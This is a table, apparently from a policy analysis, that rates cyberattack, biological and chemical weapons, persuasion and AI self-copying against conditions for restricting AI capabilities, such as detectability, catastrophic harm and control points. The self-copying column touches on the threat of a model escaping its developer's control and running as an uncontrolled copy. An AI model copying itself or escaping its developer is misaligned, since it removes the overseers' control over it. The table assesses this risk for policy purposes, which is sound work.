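| Condition | Cyberattack | Biological and chemical weapons | Persuasion | Acting and copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse is hard to detect in time | **Partly holds:** good security teams can catch it, but many targets have none | **Holds:** preparation is private and illness appears late | **Holds:** it can look like lawful campaigning | **Partly holds:** developers keep records, but missed warnings in 2026 |
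| Harm could be catastrophic | **Partly holds:** possible for vital services, but tests cover single networks | **Holds:** an epidemic could kill millions | **Unknown:** nobody has measured rival mass campaigns | **Unknown:** no escaped copy has shown what it could do, and experts disagree |
| The actor cannot pay | **Holds:** few attackers have the money | **Holds:** nobody could pay for an epidemic | **Partly holds:** parties and companies can, covert groups often can't | **Holds:** a model owns nothing, and its developer may own too little |
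| There is a control point | **Partly holds:** hosted providers, until open-weight models catch up | **Partly holds:** providers and DNA suppliers, but with gaps | **Partly holds:** providers can close accounts if they recognise the misuse | **Holds:** the developer, as long as it alone has the weights |
| Little lawful use would be lost | **Fails:** defenders need the same skill | **Partly holds:** few people need the riskiest topics, but some do vital work | **Fails:** lawful persuasion uses the same skill | **Partly holds:** few need self-copying, many need independent agents |
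| The next-best tool is much worse | **Holds:** GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy | **Unknown:** the trial compared 2025 models with the internet | **Partly holds:** AI beat the best humans, but open-weight models are untested | **Unknown:** no recent public tests compare models |
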